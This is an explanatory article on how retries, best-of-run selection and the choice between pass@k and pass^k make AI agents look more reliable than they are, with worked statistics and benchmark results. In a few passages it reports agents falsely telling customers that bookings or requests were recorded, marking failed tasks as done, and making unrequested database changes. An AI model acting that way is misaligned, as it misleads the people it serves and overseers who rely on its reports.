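# How retries and selection inflate apparent reliability in AI agent evaluations

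## What does an agent's test score say about its reliability?

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools and to a program that lets it act over many steps. It can look up a record, run code or send a message, then read the result and act again. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a check at the end of each, and usually publish only the percentage of tasks the agent completed. This score is weak evidence of how far people can depend on the agent, though readers tend to treat it as a measure of that. Agents succeed at many tasks only some of the time, so a developer can raise the score without improving the agent by letting it retry, or by testing it several times and publishing the best result.

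### One task, from the request to the grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service requests, such as changing a flight. Its airline section has 50 tasks and an invented airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and 13 functions for reading and altering the airline's database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer holds a basic economy ticket and asks for a different flight. The policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the agent has to refuse, then offer to cancel the reservation and book a new one. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the single state that correct handling would produce, and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent passes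 only if it meets both conditions.

The check looks at the database because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent may tell the customer a flight is booked when no reservation exists. Checks can also be wrong. An agent that changes a booking without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy but can still pass. On a successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

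The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the program around the model. It sends the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pair of model and scaffold, so a new scaffold makes a new agent even if the model stays the same. An attempt is one try by an agent at one task, from a clean starting state. A run is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one attempt per task. Most published scores are the share of tasks that an agent passed in a single run.

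### Why the same agent passes and then fails

If the airline customer comes back tomorrow with the same request, the same agent may get it wrong. Part of this variation is by design. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent chooses its next action. The probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for passing the case to a human, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. The agent therefore denies the same request immediately in about one attempt in fifty. Developers can adjust the spread of probabilities through a setting called temperature. In this example, lowering it from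 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869.

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the output still varies between runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the software takes.

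*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a model received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. After the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that it no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

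Rounding differences can change a model's test scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number and type of processors and the batch size, and measured how much a model's accuracy changed. On a set of 30 competition math problems, the standard deviation reached 8.4 percentage points for one small model that writes out long chains of reasoning. It never exceeded 1.9 points for two small models that answer more directly. One changed answer out of 30 moves the score by more than three points, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The contrast between long and short answers is more informative, because agents write a great deal.

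Agents also work in environments that change. The simulated customer in τ-bench words the same request differently from one attempt to the next. On a live booking site, seats sell out and services time out. Test environments change too, so two runs some months apart may not be the same test. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The audit found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, including environments that drift as outside software changes. Repairing the faults raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, though their ranking hardly changed. The time and memory that a test allows also matter. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers reset the limits on time, processors and memory, and agents then ran out of time less often.

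Small differences between attempts can decide whether an agent passes or fails because the tasks take many steps. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and each action changes what the agent sees afterwards. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks and found that two attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text.

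In one such pair they describe, the task was to alter a component of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and the model ran at temperature 0. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began to write that it would search for the component, and the other that it would check Django's source code. The first attempt searched a single file, then inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. One pair cannot prove that the choice of phrase caused the failure, since thousands of later tokens could also have differed. Still, tasks with more decisions give two attempts more chances to diverge, which fits the results of *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software. Its scores varied most on complex tasks that spanned several applications and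 least on simple operations in one.

### The success probability

Because attempts vary, a single one cannot settle whether an agent is able to change the booking, let alone whether it will do so next time. Reliability is better described by the success probability, p, which is the chance that a given agent succeeds at a given task in one attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) formally treats each attempt as a random draw that succeeds with probability p, with the agent, the task and the check held fixed. The exact value of p is unknown, and further attempts improve the estimate without changing p itself. Because p depends on both the agent and the task, another agent may have a higher or lower p for the same booking.

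Suppose that p is 0.3 for the flight change and that the agent makes five independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 0.7, so the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.168 = 0.832, or about 83%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

Both percentages describe the same agent on the same task. The 83% measures whether the agent can do the task when it has five attempts and somebody can recognize a successful one. The 0.24% measures whether it will do the task every time, for example for five customers in a row who make the same request. An agent would need a p of about 0.96 to have an 83% chance of serving all five customers correctly. Benchmarks average both kinds of figure over tasks and report them as pass@k and pass^k, respectively.

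The arithmetic assumes that every attempt starts from a clean state. A test can restore the database between attempts, but an agent that has cancelled the wrong reservation for a real customer faces a harder task on its second try. A handful of attempts also gives a very uncertain estimate of p. An agent with a p of 0.3 will fail all five attempts in 17% of five-attempt tests, and someone who saw only those failures might conclude that it could not change a booking at all.

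A benchmark score estimates the average of p over many tasks, and that average can be far from the value of p on every one of them. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent has a success probability of 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so its average is 0.35 even though no task has that probability. Two agents can also both score 50% when one always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the others, while the second has an even chance on every task. An airline could give the first agent the requests it handles well and leave the rest to its staff, but it could not predict which bookings the second agent would get wrong.

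Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish these two agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, including τ-bench, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency of outcome stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. An agent can also be consistent and perform poorly. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs.

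### Where selection enters

An agent whose results vary this much gives its developer good results and bad ones to choose from. A selection effect is a bias that arises because somebody chose results for reporting by how good they looked. The choice can fall at three points:

- Among attempts at a task, a developer lets the agent try several times and counts the task as done if any attempt succeeded.
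- Among runs or versions of an agent, a developer tests many and reports the one with the highest score.
- Among the results shown to the public, a company releases the recordings that went well and keeps the others back.

A best score can be accurate without showing whether an agent can repeat it. On one expense-reimbursement task, two models each had a best score of 0.80 over three runs. A table of best scores would rank them equally, even though one of them could not reliably repeat its 0.80.

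How much an agent's failures harm a buyer depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, yet be unacceptable in a system that acts alone. If an airline mistook the flight-change agent's 83% score for the chance of a correct booking, it would find seven in ten requests going wrong, and its customers would have no answer key to identify the errors.

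*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) shows that regulators have begun to demand evaluation without specifying how developers should carry it out. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for documented test sets and metrics but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Under such loose rules, a developer could meet the requirement with one run or with the best of twenty. Aviation has a much stricter standard. The US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate that is meaningful only if all flight hours are counted.

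A researcher comparing two agents can draw the wrong conclusion even without trying to impress anyone. Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of a new method that raises a score from 31% to 33% in a single run. A gain that small could come from luck, even if the agent is no better than before. Other groups may then spend months building on the method.

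## What do pass@k and pass^k measure?

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal pass@1, the average success probability over a benchmark's tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. Choosing the measure and the value of k therefore gives a developer considerable control over how capable or dependable an agent looks.

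### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k comes from research on generating programs automatically. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that turned plain-English descriptions of each line of a program into C++. The system could compile up to B candidate programs and check them against public test cases, but it had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within that budget. The rate was about 25% with one candidate and 44.7% with 100. Anyone with the public tests could have retried in the same way, so 44.7% was a success rate a user could achieve.

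*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave pass@k its present form. The paper introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with about eight tests each. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt at each, and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass the tests.

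Here the same tests were used to pick the winning attempt and to grade it. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k can be read as the score of an agent whose best attempt is picked by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". They also tried selecting without tests, by keeping the program whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. This solved 44.5% of the problems. A user who relied on this rule would have gained about seven of the 40 percentage points that 100 attempts appeared to add.

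The best settings also depend on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which helps pass@100 because only one attempt has to work. Tuning an agent for a high pass@100 may therefore make each attempt less likely to succeed.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. They accepted pass@k for work such as coding, where tests can identify a good solution and extra attempts help find one. But in customer service, many customers bring the same request and the agent has one chance with each, so they left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. The best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

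### Estimating both from the same attempts

Testers have to estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If they make only k attempts and check whether any succeeded, their estimate of pass@k depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n larger than k, and considered every possible group of k attempts among them. They used n = 200 for k up to 100.

Write c for the number of successes and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. C(n, k) is zero if k is larger than n. The estimates for one task are:

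- pass@k: 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of groups that contain only failures, while the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 21 of these groups contain only failures. The other 231 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 231/252, or 0.917. The estimate of pass^5 is zero because it requires five successes and the agent had only three. For pass^2, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate is 0.067.

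The shortcut of treating 3/10 as the true success probability and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.832 instead of 0.917. It is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw. The chance of a failure is then 0.7 on every draw, and the chance of five failures is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. If the attempts are not put back, the chance of another failure shrinks with each draw, from 7/10 to 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and the product is 0.083. Putting them back allows the same failure to be counted more than once, even though a repeat gives no information about what a fresh attempt would do.

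An agent with a true success probability of 0.3 has a pass@5 of 0.832, so the shortcut gives the right answer when that agent succeeds in three attempts out of ten. But the same agent will often succeed in two or four, and a tester sees only the count, not the true probability. A fair formula has to be right on average over all possible counts. The table shows what happens when p is 0.3.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this count | Estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
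|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1.000 | 0.990 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The estimates in the third column average 0.832, the correct value. The shortcut averages seven points too low because pass@5 flattens out as p rises. A count of two instead of three lowers the shortcut's result by 0.160, but a count of four raises it by only 0.090.

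Estimating pass^k by raising the observed success rate p to the kth power overstates, on average, how consistently an agent succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu trace this to the convexity of the kth power, which means that p^k rises faster and faster as p grows. If the true success rate is 0.3, the true pass^5 is 0.24%, but the shortcut averages 1.1% when the rate is estimated from ten attempts, more than four times as much. For pass@k, the shortcut has the opposite bias and understates how often an agent can succeed at least once.

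Both errors shrink as n grows, so if two developers test the same agent using the shortcut, the one who makes more attempts will tend to report the higher pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimated pass@k when n was more than five times k.

The correct formulas are right on average, but a single test can give an estimate that is far off. An agent with a p of 0.3 will fail every attempt in about 3% of ten-attempt tests, and its estimated pass@5 will then be zero. If it succeeds six times, the estimate is exactly 1, because any five of the ten attempts must include a success, though the agent could still fail five times in a row on new attempts. A published pass@k should therefore come with the number of attempts and a margin of error.

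### Unit tests are not attempts

The formulas also assume that n counts complete, independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that violates this assumption by using the number of unit tests as n and the number of tests passed as c. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, even though each program is a single failed attempt. The calculation gives only the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that passed.

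Jiang and colleagues present this as a common fault in benchmarks for coding agents, but the faulty code they examine comes from their own test framework, and they used it to score simulated programs. Their results show how large the error can be (scores of 0.96 to 0.98 where the correct figure was 0.13 or less) but not how often it occurs. They call the corrected calculation "reliability@k", but it is still pass@k, so a high value means only that at least one of k attempts is likely to succeed.

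They also ran a small trial on real software that shows why the share of tests passed is a poor measure of task completion. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made one attempt at each of five repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in public software projects. Its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it completed only one of the five tasks. One change passed all 644 tests of features that already worked and failed both tests of the behavior it was supposed to fix. This gap is expected because most tests in an established project check features that were never broken. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate.

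### Why pass@1 does not settle the other two

Testers should apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results. They cannot apply them to the benchmark's overall score, because agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k and pass^k.

The two agents from the previous section both score 50%, but their pass@5 and pass^5 differ. The agent with an even chance on every task has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and a pass^5 of 0.5⁵, or 3%. The agent that always completes the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both, because retrying never changes its results. *Beyond Pass@k* by Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), a different paper from the one by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same pair to argue that researchers should look at success rates task by task.

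These two agents are the extreme cases. If pass@1 is m, pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and pass^k lies between m^k and m. An agent that is equally likely to succeed at every task has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k for its pass@1. For the GPT-4o agent on the retail tasks, a pass@1 of 61% allowed any pass^8 from 2% to 61%. Its measured pass^8 was just under 25%, so it was dependable on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others. Estimating pass^8 by raising 0.61 to the eighth power would have greatly understated the agent's consistency.

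Dragoi and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold and reporting the share of tasks on which the agent's success probability is at least that high. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1, where a threshold t has weight k(1 − t)^(k−1). For k = 5, two thirds of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.2. For k = 100, nearly two thirds falls below 0.01, so pass@100 depends mostly on whether the agent has any chance of solving a task. The same derivation gives pass^k a weight of kt^(k−1), which for k = 5 puts two thirds of the weight on thresholds above 0.8.

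The choice of threshold can change which system looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained copies of a small language model with several methods and tested them on integration problems. A copy trained with GRPO had a pass@1 of 59.7%, against 57.9% for a copy trained with PPO, an older method. But the PPO copy succeeded at least 80% of the time on 55.7% of the problems, compared with 48.7% for the GRPO copy. The PPO copy would therefore have been better for a buyer who needed dependable answers.

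### Forecasts beyond the number of attempts

Some researchers report pass@k for values of k far above the number of attempts they made, such as a pass@1000 based on 16 attempts per task. The formula cannot be applied here because it is impossible to choose 1,000 attempts from 16. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that, in general, n attempts per task do not determine pass@k for any k above n, even if the benchmark has an unlimited number of tasks.

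A small example shows why. Suppose a tester makes two attempts at each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0 on a quarter of tasks, 2/3 on the rest | 1 on a quarter of tasks, 1/3 on the rest |
| Both attempts succeed | 1/3 of tasks | 1/3 of tasks |
| One attempt succeeds | 1/3 of tasks | 1/3 of tasks |
| Neither succeeds | 1/3 of tasks | 1/3 of tasks |
| True pass@10 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
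| True pass^10 | 1.3% | 25.0% |

The two agents produce the same results in the test, and adding tasks would only make the estimates of those thirds more precise. Trying each task three times instead of twice would begin to separate the agents, because Agent A would succeed all three times on 22% of tasks and Agent B on 28%.

In general, the chance of getting c successes in n attempts is a formula in p with no power higher than pⁿ, so test results can determine only the averages over tasks of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Pass@k also depends on the average of p^k. When k is larger than n, many mixtures of easy and hard tasks fit the same results but give different values for that average.

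An exception would arise if every task in an unlimited supply gave either two successes or two failures. Each success probability would then have to be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be the same for every k. The theorem also treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. Someone who cares only about the listed tasks can estimate each task's p from its own results, although 16 attempts are too few to estimate a p of one in a thousand well.

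Singh and Singh examined how precisely 16 attempts per problem can determine pass@1000, using a public set of results in which models had made 10,000 attempts at each problem. For Meta's Llama-3-70B on 128 mathematics problems, 16 attempts were consistent with any pass@1000 from 92.5% to 99.997%, while the full data gave a value of 96.9%. On programming contest problems, the possible range was 22% to 50%, and the full data gave 29%.

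In percentage points, the contest range is more than three times as wide as the mathematics range. The paper expresses both as ratios between failure rates, which makes the mathematics range look much worse, at a factor of 2,600 compared with 1.5 for the contest range. With 64 attempts per problem, the mathematics range shrank to about 0.1 percentage points. All these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real test on 128 problems would leave more uncertainty.

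A forecaster who wants a single figure has to assume something about how success probabilities vary across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025), by Kazdan and colleagues, found that the usual curve-fitting methods predict poorly when data are scarce. The paper proposes using a better statistical model, in which the success probabilities follow a smooth distribution from a standard family, and making extra attempts on the hardest problems.

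Singh and Singh fitted a model of this kind to results from 64 attempts per problem. On three of their four sets of problems, its predicted failure rate at 1,000 attempts was 6% to 43% too high. On the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it was too low by a factor of about 200. Llama-3-70B had solved one of those 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than a fifth of them, and a smooth curve cannot fit a single outlier like that. The predicted pass@1000 was 99.999% instead of 99.8%, which is a small difference in the success rate but a large one for someone who needs to know how often Llama-3-70B would still fail.

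Forecasts like these can be useful, particularly if developers have checked them against held-out attempts. Singh and Singh recommend labeling them as forecasts and stating the model used to make them. A developer who wants to report pass@k as a measurement needs to run at least k attempts at every task.

### Does pass@k reward sheer repetition?

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, raises a more basic objection in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. Brooker compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one chosen number. The die passes only 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" and argues that a fairly low value of k can make almost anything look good. A customer whose request succeeds once in ten tries will complain about the nine failures. Much real work also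 has several steps that must all succeed, which is why Brooker prefers pass^k for most purposes. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks that have a reliable check and no person waiting for the result.

Dragoi and colleagues found a case where guessing could explain a high pass@k. An ordinary model reached a pass@k of 100% on a set of probability problems when it had 8,192 tries at each, but the problems had only 30 different answers among them. Someone who picked one of those 30 answers at random on each try would have a pass@100 of about 97%.

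*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training methods, recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit this effect. This only partly helps, because the same blind guesser would still score 66% at k = 32. A sensible limit on k depends on how likely a random guess is to pass the check.

The comparison with a die is weaker for tasks that are hard to pass by luck. A die has the same chance on every roll, while a model can have almost no chance on some tasks. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-J, an openly available model, on HumanEval and found a pass@1 of 11.6%. If it had that chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, but its pass@100 was only 27.7%. Codex reached 70.2% with the same number of attempts. A program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident, so the gap reflects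 a real difference in what the two models could write.

Pass@k is also useful to researchers who train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior behind its successful attempts more likely. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) therefore treats a high pass@k as a sign that the model can produce correct solutions and that training could make such solutions more frequent. It also describes pass@k as an upper bound on the solutions that such training can reach.

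Milletarì and Kundu disagree with that last step and write that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training. Their caution seems justified, because practice on easier tasks may help a model solve a task it had never solved, and a solution that turns up once in thousands of attempts may be too rare to learn from.

They compared a version of the open model Qwen before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks in five fields. Its average success rate rose in all five; in banking support, for example, it rose from 48% to 62%. Pass@20 hardly changed, but the estimates of pass^k went up. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time. A company that tracked only pass@20 would have missed most of this improvement.

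## How far apart are occasional and consistent success in current agents?

The gap can be wide. On one benchmark of office tasks, an agent completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 13% every time. Another agent with almost the same average success rate completed 71% at least once and 46% every time. Three research groups published such measurements in 2026, and their figures differ a lot, partly because each group required a different kind of consistency.

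### Twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark from Microsoft and four universities. Its 507 tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent must follow a written policy while helping a simulated customer or employee, and a program checks the final state of the database.

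In one task, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application asks for permission to make changes in it. The policy requires the agent to treat this as a new access request. In one failed attempt, the agent tried to grant the permission directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, and the agent did not recover.

An attempt fails if any change to the database is missing, wrong or unnecessary. On 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for example to see whether it revealed confidential information. Li and colleagues tested 18 models in the same scaffold, with 20 attempts at each task. The table shows ten of the resulting agents, named after their models.

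| Agent | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 (20.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
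| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 44 (8.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 84.6% | 6.0% | 18 (3.6%) |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 46.0% | 0.7% | 0 |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 comes first of the 18 agents on pass@20 but seventh on the number of tasks it passed every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is eleventh on pass@20, fifth on pass@1 and second on tasks passed every time. By citing different measures, Anthropic and Moonshot could each truthfully advertise their own agent, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi-K3, as the best on this benchmark.

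Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra have pass@1 scores less than a point apart, well within the margin of error, but they differ greatly in consistency. GPT-6 Astra always passed 231 tasks and always failed 147, so its results varied on only a quarter of the benchmark. Kimi-K3's results varied on 408 tasks, or 80% of the benchmark, so a company would learn much less from a trial about which requests to give Kimi-K3.

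### Two ways to calculate pass^20

The last two columns of the table differ because Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, a shortcut that overstates consistency on average. A task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 then adds 0.36 to the total rather than 0. This is how Grok-4.3 got a pass^20 of 0.7% without passing any task all 20 times, and how GPT-5.2 got 11.8% although it passed only 8.7% of tasks every time.

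Li and colleagues chose the shortcut because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak agents hard to tell apart. That aim is reasonable, but the shortcut makes the published column a poor measure of how consistently the stronger agents succeed. With exactly 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks passed all 20 times, which is shown in the last column.

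Claude Opus 5's row seems to be calculated differently from the others. Its published pass^20 is 47.53%, or exactly 241 of 507 tasks. Another 160 tasks had mixed results, with an average success rate of about 60%, and the shortcut would almost certainly have added something to the score for them. The published column therefore probably understates Claude Opus 5's lead over the other agents. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is small on either calculation, and the two agents' margins of error overlap almost completely.

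An agent that passes a task 20 times in a row may still fail the next attempt. An agent with a success probability of 0.86 fails about one attempt in seven, but it still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. Claude Opus 5 was probably slightly lucky on some of the 241 tasks it always passed.

Other features of the test make agents look less consistent than they are. Li and colleagues count a server error as a failed attempt. One such error in 20 attempts lowers a task's average success rate by five percentage points, but the task no longer counts as passed every time.

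The simulated customer also varies. It is a language model (GPT-5.4-mini) told to use only the facts it is given. Li and colleagues had two other models review 19,390 of its replies, and the reviewing models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The flag rate was 24% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 2% in those with Claude Opus 5, so errors by the simulated customer may explain some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency.

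### Failures that look like successes

Kimi-K3's 94% pass@20 is useful to a company only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Microsoft's launch post for ThinkingBox describes an agent that told a hotel guest it had recorded a special request when the field in the booking was still empty, so the guest would discover the mistake at check-in.

Such failures are common. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the agents. In 85% of them, the agent ended by marking the task as done and asked no further questions. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records, so a log of its actions would show apparent progress.

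In 43% of the failed attempts, the agent also made a database change that the task did not call for, such as adding a duplicate record. Pass@20 does not account for the work of finding and reversing these changes.

### Sixteen correct answers to easy questions

Results also vary on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the results describe models, not agents.

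The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The model answers each question six times. Its "family pass^4" is the chance that, when four of the six answers to each question in a family are picked at random, all 16 are correct.

The family's score is the product of the ordinary pass^4 estimates for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly in all six attempts and the fourth in five of six. The fourth question's estimated pass^4 is 5/15, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

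The matching measure of occasional success, "family pass@4", is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is correct. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
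| GPT-6.2 Astra, most reasoning | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, least reasoning | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 100% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

These family gaps are much larger than the single-question gaps, which ranged from 0.4 to 31 points. A model gets full credit for family pass@4 if it always answers one of the four questions correctly and always fails the other three. The family gap therefore reflects both changing answers to the same question and failing some versions of a question while passing others.

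For GPT-6.2 Astra, almost all of the gap comes from the second problem. Its pass@4 and pass^4 on single questions are nearly equal, so it almost always gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to questions that a model failed all six times, and half to questions with mixed results.

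Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail easy tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. The family pass@4 scores near 100% are weak evidence for this, since solving one easy variant is enough to pass a family. The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. In most families where one of the top 12 models gave any wrong answer, it still answered three of the four variants correctly every time. A model that could not count objects at all would probably fail more of the variants.

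Some questions were hard for nearly every model. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models made few mistakes on the other three. Asking a second model would often have produced another wrong answer.

More reasoning made some models more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the same pass@4 with the least and the most reasoning, but its pass^4 was seven points higher with the most. The extra reasoning mainly helped it answer questions correctly every time, and hardly changed which ones it could answer at least once. Other models, including Gemini 4 Neon, showed no measurable gain. Reasoning also helped far less with pictures than with text, and errors in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers.

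### Questions chosen because models failed them

Selection in *Humanity's First Exam* makes AI systems look less reliable than they are, the opposite of its usual effect. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants, adding two models to the panel. Later they removed one variant from each family, choosing the one that models found easiest unless a reviewer had flagged a different one.

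The scores therefore measure performance on easy questions known to cause trouble. The same models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team did not choose questions based on those models' failures. But new models often share the weaknesses of older ones, so the filter would still lower their scores.

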